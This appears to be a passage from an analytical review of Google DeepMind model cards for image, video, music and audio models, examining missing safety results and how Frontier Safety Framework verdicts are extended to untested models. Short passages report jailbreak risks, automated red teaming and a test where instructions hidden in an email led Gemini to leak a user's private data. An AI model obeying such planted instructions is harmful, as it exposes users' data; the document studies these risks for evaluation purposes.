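- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Bad medical advice is mainly a risk of text. The list omits deepfakes and misinformation, which the company tested for in Veo 3. The company introduces the list with the word "including", so it may have tested for both, but the cards don't show that it did.

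The image cards refer readers to the parent model for further details on content safety. According to the parent's card, Google DeepMind filtered harmful material from Gemini 3 Pro's training data "on a case-by-case basis", including pornography, violent content and child sexual abuse material. This filtering is another procedure, and the parent's test results cover text output, not images.

A protection may exist even if a model card doesn't mention it. The three image cards mention safety filtering as a product-level mitigation but not SynthID watermarking, yet Google DeepMind states on its product page for Nano Banana 2 that images made with the model carry the SynthID watermark. It also mentions evaluations of child safety and representation on that page, again without results. Readers can therefore use the product page alongside the cards to find out which protections exist, but not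 how well they work.

### Lyria 3 and Lyria 3.5

Music raises different problems from pictures, since a song can contain hateful lyrics, imitate a living singer's voice or reproduce someone else's words. In the Lyria 3 card, Google DeepMind forbids uses that violate other people's privacy or intellectual property, but it doesn't report whether it tested for imitation or copying. It lists development tests, human red teaming and a review before release as evaluation steps. The list doesn't include assurance evaluations, though the company describes it as incomplete.

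The quality section of this card has no numbers either. The company writes that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity and follows prompts for lyrics more accurately. The difference in detail between the quality and safety reporting is smaller than in the image cards because the whole card is vague.

According to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, Lyria 3.5 has filters that block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. These safeguards are more specific than any in the Lyria 3 card. To judge them, a reader would need to know how often such requests get through, for example when a user describes a singer without naming them.

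The Lyria 3 card has a note that it covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", but the index has a separate card for Lyria 3.5, which is the better one to use for the newer model. One reason is that tests with written prompts can't show how a model responds to images. Google DeepMind lists only text as an input for Lyria 3, while The Next Web reports that developers can give Lyria 3.5 up to ten images.

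### Gemini Omni Flash and the editing of speech

Gemini Omni Flash can edit existing videos as well as make new ones, so a user can start from footage of a real person. In the May 2026 card, Google DeepMind says that the model can change what people say in a video, and that the company is restricting this ability "for now" while it works out how to offer it safely.

This is a procedure rather than a test result, but it is the most informative safety statement in the card because it identifies a specific ability that could cause harm and describes what the company did about it. Most of the other mitigations, such as "advanced production filters", are described too generally for a reader to connect them to a particular risk.

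In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google exempts its avatar feature from the restriction. According to Agentpedia, an independent website, avatars are digital versions of users themselves, made with their own voices. The restriction also doesn't stop a user from changing who appears to be speaking. Google DeepMind advertises on its product page that a user can supply a picture of a character, who will then match the motion and dialogue of the original video. Whether this works with a picture of a real person depends on the filters, and the card contains no results for those.

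The list of evaluation steps adds automated red teaming, which the company uses to test the model "at scale". Unlike a human red team, an automated system can run thousands of attacks consistently and count how many succeed, but Google DeepMind doesn't publish a figure. As with Lyria 3, the list doesn't include assurance evaluations.

The company had promised to publish quality results for five capabilities once developers could use the model: making video from text, from images and from reference material, editing video, and generating images. Developers got access on 30 June 2026, the release date in Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*. Google DeepMind updated the card 58 days later. Agentpedia's guide, written after the update, still describes the card's account of capabilities as qualitative and notes that the model launched without benchmark scores, but this is only secondhand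 evidence of what the card contains. The product page claims only that the model delivers "exceptional results".

Even if Google DeepMind kept its promise in full, the promise covered only capabilities. It never undertook to publish safety results for Omni Flash.

### A worked example: Veo 3.1 Lite

The Veo 3.1 Lite card gives figures that let a reader compare the model with Veo 3.1 Fast. In Google DeepMind's comparison, Veo 3.1 Lite won 54.6% of the time on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts that included an image.

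These percentages come from samples, and another set of prompts would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much they might vary. For a win rate *p* on *n* prompts, the usual approximation is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the text prompts, the square root of 0.546 × 0.454 / 1,000 is about 0.0157. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points. The same steps for the image prompts give 3.8 points.

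| Test of Veo 3.1 Lite | Result | Prompts | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, video from text | 54.6% wins | 1,000 | 51.5% to 57.7% |
| Quality, video from an image | 47.2% wins | 646 | 43.4% to 51.0% |
| Content safety | "Did not see safety regression" | Not given | Impossible to calculate |

The interval for text lies entirely above 50%, so Veo 3.1 Lite's lead there is probably real. Its apparent disadvantage for images could be due to chance, because that interval includes 50%.

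The calculation treats each prompt as one independent judgement and ignores ties, which could change the conclusion. If raters often had no preference, and the company counted those cases as not winning, a model with 47.2% wins might still have won more often than it lost. The card doesn't explain how the company treated ties.

The safety result allows none of this. To compare two models, a reader would need the number of prompts and the number of violations by each model. The size of the test matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Lite each broke the rules on 20 of 1,000 prompts, or 2%. The company could truthfully write that it saw no regression. But if the two sets of results were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the models would be about 1.2 percentage points. The test could easily have missed a rise from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase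 in violations. With 10,000 prompts per model, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, and the test would be unlikely to miss a rise of that size.

The wording on safety is consistent with either test, and also with a much smaller one. Readers can't tell from it how large a rise the company would have called a regression.

The card also compares quality with Veo 3.1 Fast but safety with Veo 3.1. Readers have to follow the link to the Veo 3 card to learn how safe the baseline was, and the May 2025 version of that card doesn't include a violation rate either.

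## What the Gemini audio cards report on content safety

The simplest way to build a voice assistant is to connect three programs. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Both the request and the reply exist as text, so the developer can check them with ordinary text filters. The language model receives no audio, and the synthesiser usually has a fixed set of voices.

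A native-audio model does all of this itself. Because it takes in and produces sound directly, it can use things that a transcript leaves out, such as tone, accent, hesitation and background noise. The Gemini 2.5 technical report says that Google's dialogue model can respond to a user's tone and ignore speech that isn't addressed to it. Developers can control the style, pace and accent of the model's voice. They can still transcribe the conversation and filter the transcript, but that check misses anything that is only in the sound.

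### Risks that speech adds

Speech creates or increases at least five risks:

- A model that can speak in many voices may be able to imitate a real person, which would help someone commit fraud or fake a politician's statement.
- It may recognise people by their voices and so identify someone who wants to stay anonymous.
- It may guess a speaker's nationality, class or health from an accent or manner of speaking. Wrong guesses can lead to unfair treatment, and correct ones can invade privacy.
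- A voice that sounds warm, hurt or urgent may influence listeners more than the same words on a screen, or make them emotionally dependent on the model.
- The model may answer a spoken request that it would refuse in writing, especially if its developer did most of the safety training with text. Speech from a television or a bystander could also contain instructions that the user never gave.

Google's six categories of forbidden content for Gemini, which also appear in the image cards, fit this list poorly. They concern the content of a reply, so they cover a harmful answer to a spoken request but not a perfect imitation of someone's voice reading harmless text. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind separately tells developers not to build the model into systems that engage in "misrepresentation". This rule for developers doesn't show whether a Gemini model would refuse to imitate someone.

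### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

The March 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live covers performance in detail. It reports three tests, two of them run by outside companies. The table compares the model with the December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio. "High" and "minimal" refer to how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Test | Run by | 3.1 Flash Live, high | 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 2.5 Flash native audio, high |
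|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge (long spoken conversations) | Scale AI | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| Big Bench Audio (questions about 1,000 recordings) | Artificial Analysis | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio (linked travel-booking commands) | Google DeepMind | 90.8% | Not given | 71.5% |
| Content safety | Google DeepMind | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The model scored 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions and stays consistent through a long dialogue. This was the best result in the chart but far from the maximum. A developer's safety rules are also instructions, so a model that loses track of instructions might lose track of those too. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, and no other result in the card settles it.

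The results also depend heavily on the thinking setting. The Decoder, citing Artificial Analysis, reports a response time of 2.98 seconds at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal. The model scores about 25 points lower on Big Bench Audio at minimal thinking. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a separate document with the same three tests, reports that the older model scored 69% at that setting. The new model therefore leads by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 recordings.

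A safety result would need the same detail, because a model that reasons less before speaking might also refuse less reliably. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro's safety results in Deep Think mode, an optional setting for harder problems, were consistent with its original assessment. That shows little about safety when a model thinks less than usual.

Big Bench Audio is somewhat relevant to the risk that a model will guess traits from a speaker's accent. Google DeepMind says it tests five skills, including identifying accents and languages. A translator needs to recognise languages, but the ability to place an accent also helps a model guess where somebody comes from. The company treats this ability only as a skill. Its description of the test may be inaccurate, however, since the chart in the same card labels it "Speech Reasoning", an odd name for a test that includes captioning audio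 and recognising sounds.

The card describes features that could make a voice more emotionally appealing just as positively. The company advertises "human-like spoken responses" and, according to The Decoder, claims the model is better at detecting pitch and emotions. The card reports no test of whether users become attached to the voice or trust it too much.

In the safety section, Google DeepMind mentions "red teaming activities", lists three types of evaluation and repeats the six categories of forbidden content. It gives no content-safety results, not even a qualitative comparison with the older model. The only result in the section concerns the Frontier Safety Framework and relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable use, and risks and mitigations.

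Google DeepMind could fill part of this gap with the method it used for ComplexFuncBench, the travel-booking test, where it generated a spoken version of each written prompt. It could do the same with the prompts from its text safety tests and compare how often the model breaks the rules with written and spoken prompts. Synthetic speech might not represent strong accents, shouting or a noisy room, but the comparison would show whether speaking a request gets past safeguards that work on text.

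Voice imitation matters more for the text-to-speech model that Google DeepMind added to the index entry in April, because that product is made to generate speech on request. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, advertises control over style, pace and accent. Google also says that all the model's audio carries a SynthID watermark, and refers readers to the model card for its approach to safety. The March text covers only Flash Live, so the April version is the place to check for any test of imitation.

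### What the Gemini 3 Pro card adds about audio

Gemini 3 Pro accepts audio input, and Google DeepMind lists speech and other audio in its training data. The model outputs only text, so testing it can't show anything about the voice of a model derived from it. Its model card could still contain useful evidence about how it handles spoken requests, since a tester can speak to it and read the answer.

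The table of safety results has no row for audio. Its rows cover text, multilingual text, images with text answers, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals. A minus sign means fewer policy violations. The text and image results moved in opposite directions, as they did in all four comparisons in the Gemini 2.5 report.

| Model | Compared with | Text prompts | Image prompts | Audio prompts |
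|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −14.3% | +4.6% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −12.7% | +5.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −8.2% | +6.4% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.9% | +1.8% | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4% | +3.1% | Not given |

Someone who saw only the text results would have concluded each time that the new model was safer. The image results show that progress on written prompts need not carry over to another kind of input, which is a reason not to assume that it carries over to audio. The company reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses on images were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so they aren't proof of serious harm.

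Google DeepMind also reports its human red teamers' findings in words. Gemini 3 Pro met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, performed as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content policies generally, and raised no egregious concerns in a wider search for problems. The company doesn't state whether any red teamers spoke aloud to the model.

The two main risks in the parent card are vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Both matter for a voice assistant, especially the second, because people use Flash Live for continuous conversation. The card's mitigations include filtering the training data, further training with feedback, and product-level safety filters. None is specific to speech, and SynthID isn't on the list.

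Gemini 3 Pro is also an awkward stand-in for an audio model. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page for business customers, Google did not design the model to prioritise audio understanding and recommends other models to customers who need high performance in it.

### Gemini 3.5 Audio and Gemini 3.8 Audio

Google DeepMind discloses speech-specific limits for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The translation may change voice after a long pause, or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. The model can also misidentify the language when a speaker has a non-native accent, when two languages are similar, or when people switch rapidly between languages. It may let some background noise through, and noise can distort the output when the model is set to repeat speech already in the target language.

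Some of these faults, which the company presents as problems of quality, could cause harm. If one voice speaks the words of several people, a listener may attribute a statement to the wrong person. Trouble with non-native accents could disadvantage people who already have difficulty making themselves understood, such as a patient who speaks to a doctor in a second language. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to measure such differences for each group of speakers, but the card contains only a warning and gives no error rates by accent.

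The warning about getting stuck on one voice also suggests that the translator normally changes its voice from speaker to speaker. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card how the model chooses these voices or whether they resemble the original speakers' own, which is what a reader would most need to know to judge the risk of imitation. In the June version, Google DeepMind wrote that it measured "voice drift" (changes in the output voice during a session), but it treated this as a matter of naturalness and published no figures in the card.

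The other two models in the August card, Transcribe and Transcribe Live, produce only text, so they can't imitate a voice or speak persuasively. The more relevant risk is that they could help identify speakers. Android Authority reports that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can attribute speech in a recording to up to three speakers, with experimental support for more. This doesn't name the speakers, but a user who recognizes one of them can see everything that person said. Google DeepMind doesn't mention the feature in the card. It lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts as the transcription models' limits, as in the Gemini 3 Pro card. A hallucination in a transcript can mean words that nobody spoke, which is more serious in a medical record than in a casual chat.

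As with Flash Live, the company reports no content-safety result for any of the three models and leaves safety policies and mitigations to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The lists of evaluation types differ between the cards:

| Card and version | Evaluation types listed | Red teaming | Content-safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Development evaluations; human red teaming; automated red teaming; ethics and safety reviews | Two of the listed types | Measured changes and findings in words |
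| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Development evaluations; human evaluations by specialists; ethics and safety reviews | In the introduction only | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, June 2026 | Development evaluations; ethics and safety reviews, including human evaluation of the final model | Not mentioned | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | Development evaluations; human evaluations by specialists; ethics and safety reviews | In the introduction only | None |

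The March and August cards both report human evaluations. The parent card describes human red teaming by specialists "who sit outside of the model development team" and who deliberately look for weaknesses. The corresponding line for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also mentions specialists and the aim of checking that the model follows policy, but it doesn't mention that the specialists are independent or that they deliberately look for weaknesses. All these lists of evaluations are explicitly incomplete, so Google DeepMind may have done the same work on the audio models, but the cards don't show whether it did.

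Red teaming appears in the August version of the 3.5 card but not in the June version. Google DeepMind may have red-teamed the translator after June, red-teamed only the new transcription models, or just updated a standard paragraph. The August version also adds a reference to the card for the parent model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more on the evaluation approach. Google DeepMind may have repeated the parent model's tests on the audio models, or the parent card may only explain the general method.

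Google DeepMind's index lists a single card from September 2026 for the four Gemini 3.8 Audio products. The index shows no evaluation types or safety results for them, and neither the March card nor the August card covers these models.

### Audio safety in the Gemini 2.5 technical report

The fullest statement about audio safety is in Google's June 2025 technical report, which predates all these cards. Google writes there that its content policies apply to every form of input, and that its assurance evaluations checked every modality of the Gemini 2.5 family for forbidden content, unfair bias and "any modality-specific risk areas". It doesn't name those areas, but voice imitation could be one for speech.

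Google reports lower violation rates than in earlier Gemini generations "in most modalities". It compared text, image, video and audio inputs, found a relatively higher rate for images, and described the overall rates as low. This finding includes spoken input, unlike any in the later audio cards, but it is hard to use because Google doesn't specify whether audio was an exception to "most". The rates are also compared by input, so they don't show separately how safe the model's own speech was. The comparison predates the September and December 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 native audio.

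One of Google's bias tests for images could be adapted to accents. Google showed its models pictures of people and checked how often they made "ungrounded inferences". These are guesses that the picture and prompt can't support. They had become less common since Gemini 1.5, but the models still made them more often about people with lighter skin. Google reports no such test for speech, but a tester could play recordings of people with different accents and ask about their jobs, education or nationality.

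The report also gives actual violation rates from automated red teaming, in which some Gemini models attack the model being tested and others judge its answers. This testing found violations of the dangerous content policy in 26.9% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, but they show that Google can publish a violation rate and explain its method. Google describes the attacks as "natural language queries" and doesn't mention any that used speech.

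Google also tested whether instructions hidden in an email could make Gemini send a user's private information to someone else. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, three attack methods succeeded in 40.8%, 4.2% and 53.6% of 500 scenarios. The spoken equivalent would be a voice in a video or across the room telling an assistant to send a message or change a booking. Google designed the 2.5 dialogue model to ignore speech that isn't meant for it, but doesn't report how well this works when someone is deliberately trying to get the model to respond.

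## Checking whether a card applies the Frontier Safety Framework

The frontier-safety statements in the cards concern severe harm, which Google DeepMind judges against the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF): the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and the lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). A card may mention the FSF even if the company never tested the model in question against those thresholds. Four questions, asked in this order, help a reader find out:

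1. Does the card name the FSF?
2. Does it give a verdict against a threshold, such as "CCL not reached"?
3. Which model did the company test to reach that verdict?
4. If it tested a different model, what reason does it give for extending the result to this one?

| Card and version | FSF named | Verdict | Model tested | Reason for extending the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, April 2025 | No | None, but severe risks "low" | Veo 2, method not given | Not applicable |
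| Imagen 4, May 2025 | No | None | None given | None |
| Veo 3, May 2025 | No | None, but "little evidence" of some severe risks | Veo 3, method not given | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Yes | No CCL reached by the parent | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Yes | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Likely to perform similarly" |
| Lyria 3, March 2026 | No | None | None given | None |
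| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Yes | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Less capable" |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 | No | None | None given | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Only through a link | None | None given | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, June 2026 | Yes | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Less capable" |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | Yes | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | No "meaningful new" relevant capabilities |

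None of these cards reports the result of a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) test on the model it documents. Google DeepMind gives an FSF conclusion for every Gemini variant with a named parent model, including two that generate images, but not for any of the standalone generators. Omni Flash fits neither group. Google DeepMind lists it under "Gemini" in the index, but its May card has no "Model dependencies" line and so names no parent model whose conclusion could apply to it.

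The same questions apply to the newer cards and later versions in the index. The May versions of the Veo 3 and Omni Flash cards have no "Frontier Safety" heading, so readers can check whether the revised versions add one.

The Gemini 3 Pro Image card shows why the fourth question matters. Google DeepMind writes that "we perform testing following the guidelines" in the FSF, but doesn't specify which model it tests. It then reports that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any CCL. It doesn't connect this result to the image model, so readers have to assume that training the model to generate images added no dangerous capabilities. Three months later, Google DeepMind included a sentence making this connection in the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card.

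### The severe-risk statements in the Veo cards

The Veo 2 and Veo 3 cards contain statements that look like frontier assessments. For Veo 2, Google DeepMind reported low risks for self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers), tool use, cybersecurity and CBRNE, which is CBRN plus explosives. For Veo 3, it found "little evidence" of risk in the first three areas and "limited domain specific capability" in CBRNE.

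Neither card gives a threshold, describes a test or names the FSF, although version 2.0 had been public since February 2025. The list of risks also doesn't match the current framework. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no separate domain for self-replication or explosives, and Google DeepMind treats tool use as an ability that cuts across domains.

The change of wording between the two cards also matters. "Low" is a judgement about the size of a risk, but a company can find "little evidence" after either a brief search or a thorough one. "Limited" capability is more than none, but the card doesn't describe what Veo 3 managed to do. A video generator might, for example, show a laboratory procedure correctly or put accurate text on a whiteboard in the background.

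Some of these findings are predictable from the type of output. Veo returns a video file and cannot run commands or move its own weights to another machine, so nobody would expect it to replicate itself. The CBRNE finding is less predictable because a video can give viewers instructions.

The FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro describes its tests in enough detail that a critic can argue they are too easy or too narrow. The Veo cards contain nothing comparable. For CBRN risks, Google DeepMind used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red teaming. The experts divided each scenario into stages, tried to get useful help from the model at each one, and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. For cyber attacks, the company let the model try each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

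### The link in the Omni Flash card

The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash has no frontier assessment, but the PDF links to the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report on Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who searches the file for "fsf" could mistake the link for evidence that Google DeepMind had assessed Omni Flash.

The link's position suggests a more modest purpose, which is to point readers to background reading on Gemini. The link comes just before the one for SynthID and is most likely attached to the phrase "our safety approach to our other Gemini models", which introduces a short list of mitigations. The May 2025 Veo 3 card appears to use a link for the same purpose. In a similar sentence, about following "similar approaches to Gemini efforts", it links to the technical report on Gemini 1.5.

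The linked report can't serve as an assessment of what Omni Flash can do, because Google published it six months before the Omni Flash card and it covers a model that produces only text. The link does support the claim that Google takes a similar approach to safety across Gemini models.

### How the audio cards extend a verdict

In the audio cards, Google DeepMind makes an explicit argument from a tested model to an untested one. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind argues as follows:

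- **Premise 1:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its Deep Think mode, is the company's most generally capable model.
- **Premise 2:** Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the CCLs.
- **Premise 3:** Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Conclusion:** "Gemini 3.1 Flash" is unlikely to reach any CCL.

The conclusion omits the word "Live". This is probably a slip, since the index has no card for a plain Gemini 3.1 Flash.

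The argument needs a further premise that the company doesn't state. "Less capable" has to mean less capable in *every* domain with a threshold, and not just overall. Let *C* stand for a model's ability in one domain and *T* for the threshold in that domain. The company has evidence that *C*(3.1 Pro) < *T*. To conclude that *C*(Flash Live) < *T*, it is enough to know that

*C*(Flash Live) ≤ *C*(3.1 Pro)

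in that same domain. A lower average across domains doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that a parent model scores 90 for coding, 80 for chemistry and 40 for persuasion, an average of 70, while its voice variant scores 60 for each. The variant is less capable on average, but it would cross a persuasion threshold of 50 that the parent didn't reach.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument is weakest for persuasion. Overall ability is a reasonable guide for cyber attacks or weapons, because both depend on knowledge and reasoning, which a smaller, faster model usually has less of. Persuasion may also depend on tone, timing and the impression of talking to a person, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, can speak.

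For Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, Google DeepMind used the same "less capable" argument in June 2026. In August, Google DeepMind replaced it with a different one, which also covers the two transcription models:

- **Premise 1:** Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash are the company's most generally capable models.
- **Premise 2:** Neither reached any TCL or CCL.
- **Premise 3:** Compared with them, none of the three audio models has meaningful new capabilities relevant to those levels, or material increases in performance on frontier safety.
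- **Conclusion:** None of the three is likely to reach any CCL.

This is the better argument, because its third premise concerns the abilities the thresholds measure. It still holds if a model gains a new skill, such as speaking, that isn't relevant to a threshold. Its wording also follows the FSF's own test for when a new version needs another assessment, which doesn't use the phrase "less capable".

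The August argument mentions TCLs in its premises, but its conclusion covers only CCLs. Google DeepMind may have left TCLs out of the conclusion by accident, since *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses nearly the same argument and includes them there.

The other unresolved point is the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no TCL. The company refers readers to that model's February 2026 card, which dates from two months before TCLs existed and contains verdicts only on CCLs. This hardly matters for stealth and situational awareness, because the new TCL has almost the same definition as a CCL that Google had already tested, "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". But the February card has no verdict that corresponds to the new CBRN TCL, and the only one is in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

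The argument in the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card is weaker than either of these. Google DeepMind writes that the image model is "likely to perform similarly" to Gemini 3.1 Pro and is therefore unlikely to reach a CCL. But a model that performs similarly might be slightly better in some domains, which would matter most for cyber attacks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold. The card for the image model's parent, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't add a separate test, since Google DeepMind cites the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro Preview there.

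### What evidence each argument would need

To support the claim that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is "less capable" than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company would need results for both models on tests from each FSF domain. The Flash Live card doesn't include them. None of its three benchmarks covers an FSF domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't appear in any of the charts. The company writes only that "our assessments have shown" the difference.

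Suitable tests exist, such as RE-Bench, which Google uses for machine-learning research. It is a set of research engineering tasks scored against human solutions, where 1 is the human reference. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27. If Flash Live scored 0.5, readers would have good reason to accept that it was less capable in that domain. But they couldn't tell from any RE-Bench score whether its voice made it more persuasive.

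To support the claim that a model has no "meaningful new" capabilities, the company would need to list what the model can do that the tested models can't, and explain why each ability is irrelevant to each threshold. It would need to test any ability whose relevance is uncertain. The claim is easy to support for the transcription models, which write down what people have said. It is a little harder for Live Translate, which produces speech but mostly relays other people's words.

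Flash Live is the difficult case because it holds open-ended conversations in a human-sounding voice, so its abilities are the most likely to matter for manipulation. In its March card, however, the company relied on the "less capable" argument, which doesn't address new abilities. The company used the better argument in the card for three other models, where it matters less.

Even the full assessment of Gemini 3 Pro relied partly on inferring from one version to another. Google DeepMind ran its complete set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of the model, found no material change in capability afterwards, and ran limited extra tests on the final version as a precaution. The inference is more convincing there than in the audio cards, because the two versions were closely related, they produced the same kind of output, and the company checked the final one directly. The audio cards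 don't report a similar check.

### Which model the verdict rests on

Google DeepMind has changed the tested model several times, so the date of a card matters:

| Model | Date of card | Basis of the verdict | Alert thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Tested under FSF 3.0 | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Tested under FSF 3.0 | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Tested under FSF 3.1 | Cyber and CBRN |
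| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Inherited from Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given separately |

For the August audio card, the most recent tested model is Gemini 3.7 Flash. That was still true after Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in September, because the company assessed the new model by comparing it with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini 3.8 Audio card followed three weeks later, and its readers should check whether it cites a tested model or Gemini 3.8 Flash. If it cites Gemini 3.8 Flash, its verdict is two inferences away from a full test.

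Google published the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026, later than any audio card in the index. If Google tested Argon directly, cards published after that date, such as the one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, may rely on Argon. The August audio card still relies on the older models it names.

The shift to Gemini 3.7 Flash also makes the inherited verdicts harder to rely on. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind describes its strategy as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for a CCL, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the CCL itself. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, that assumption no longer holds, and the company has to examine the model more closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was above the threshold in one domain, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is above it in two.

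The CBRN result for Gemini 3.7 Flash was fairly close. Some expert red teamers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind still concluded that the model was below the CCL, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Google DeepMind also ruled out the CBRN TCL with "reasonable confidence".

These two results are hard to reconcile. An alert threshold is just below the CCL, so a model that has crossed the alert threshold should also have crossed the lower TCL, unless the TCL falls between the alert threshold and the CCL or the two assessments measure different things. Google doesn't explain this in the card.

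The buffer can no longer support the argument in CBRN and cyber, so the argument depends on a valid comparison between the models. This doesn't suggest that an audio model is close to being useful for weapons. In harmful manipulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash remains below the alert threshold. But the buffer allows for ordinary progress between tests, and the company doesn't claim that it also allows for a new way of reaching people, such as speech.

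### Which models the framework covers

Google DeepMind changed the framework's rules in April 2026, which affects how to judge a missing assessment. The table compares version 3.0, from September 2025, with version 3.1.

| Situation | FSF 3.0 | FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "frontier AI model" | Not defined | Trained on a large dataset, with "significant generality", a wide range of tasks and high-impact capabilities |
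| First external release of a new frontier model | Risk assessment | Full assessment against CCLs and TCLs, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
| Later version of a frontier model | New assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | The same condition, plus a belief by Google that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
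| Model not on the frontier | Not mentioned | Google "may" check whether it needs a full assessment |

The definition in version 3.1 adds that a frontier model's agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". On its website, Google DeepMind describes frontier models more simply as "our most powerful foundation models".

The rule for later versions matters most for the audio models. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. According to the cards, the company built Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio on Gemini 3 Pro, so both are probably versions of that model. But the cards don't describe how the company derived them. If it trained a smaller model from scratch on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs, that model might count as new.

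Flash Live came out in March 2026, under version 3.0 of the framework, which required a further assessment when a model gained a meaningful new capability. On a plain reading, speech is such a capability for a model that previously only wrote. Google could reply that the rule's stated purpose was to catch changes in risk, so a new capability that leaves the risk unchanged might not count as meaningful. It could also point out that the duty lasted only "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model", and that by March it had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro. On one reading, this ended the duty to reassess versions of the older model, even those with new abilities.

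Version 3.1 drops the time limit but gives Google more discretion. A new form of output no longer triggers a full assessment by itself. Google must also believe that the increase in capability could materially weaken its case for accepting the risk. But version 3.1 explicitly lists "modality" among the characteristics Google considers when looking for such changes. Readers can therefore reasonably expect Google to have considered the addition of speech to Gemini 3.5 Audio, although the August card gives only the outcome.

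The June card for Live Translate has a smaller problem. It links to version 3.0 of the framework, although version 3.1 had come out about two months earlier, and its conclusion covers only CCLs. The August revision added the missing mention of TCLs to the premises.

### The case that a video or image generator falls outside

Veo 3.1 and Imagen 4 are a poor fit for the definition in version 3.1 of the framework. Each does a narrow range of tasks, even if it does them well. Neither writes software, plans projects or operates other programs, so their agentic and reasoning abilities are far below Gemini's.

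The thresholds are another reason not to run the full set of tests on a video generator. A model reaches the cyber CCL by giving attackers substantial help with high-impact attacks, and the machine-learning CCLs by speeding up or automating AI research. A generator that returns an eight-second clip can't do either, so the tests would use up experts' time to confirm something already clear from its output format.

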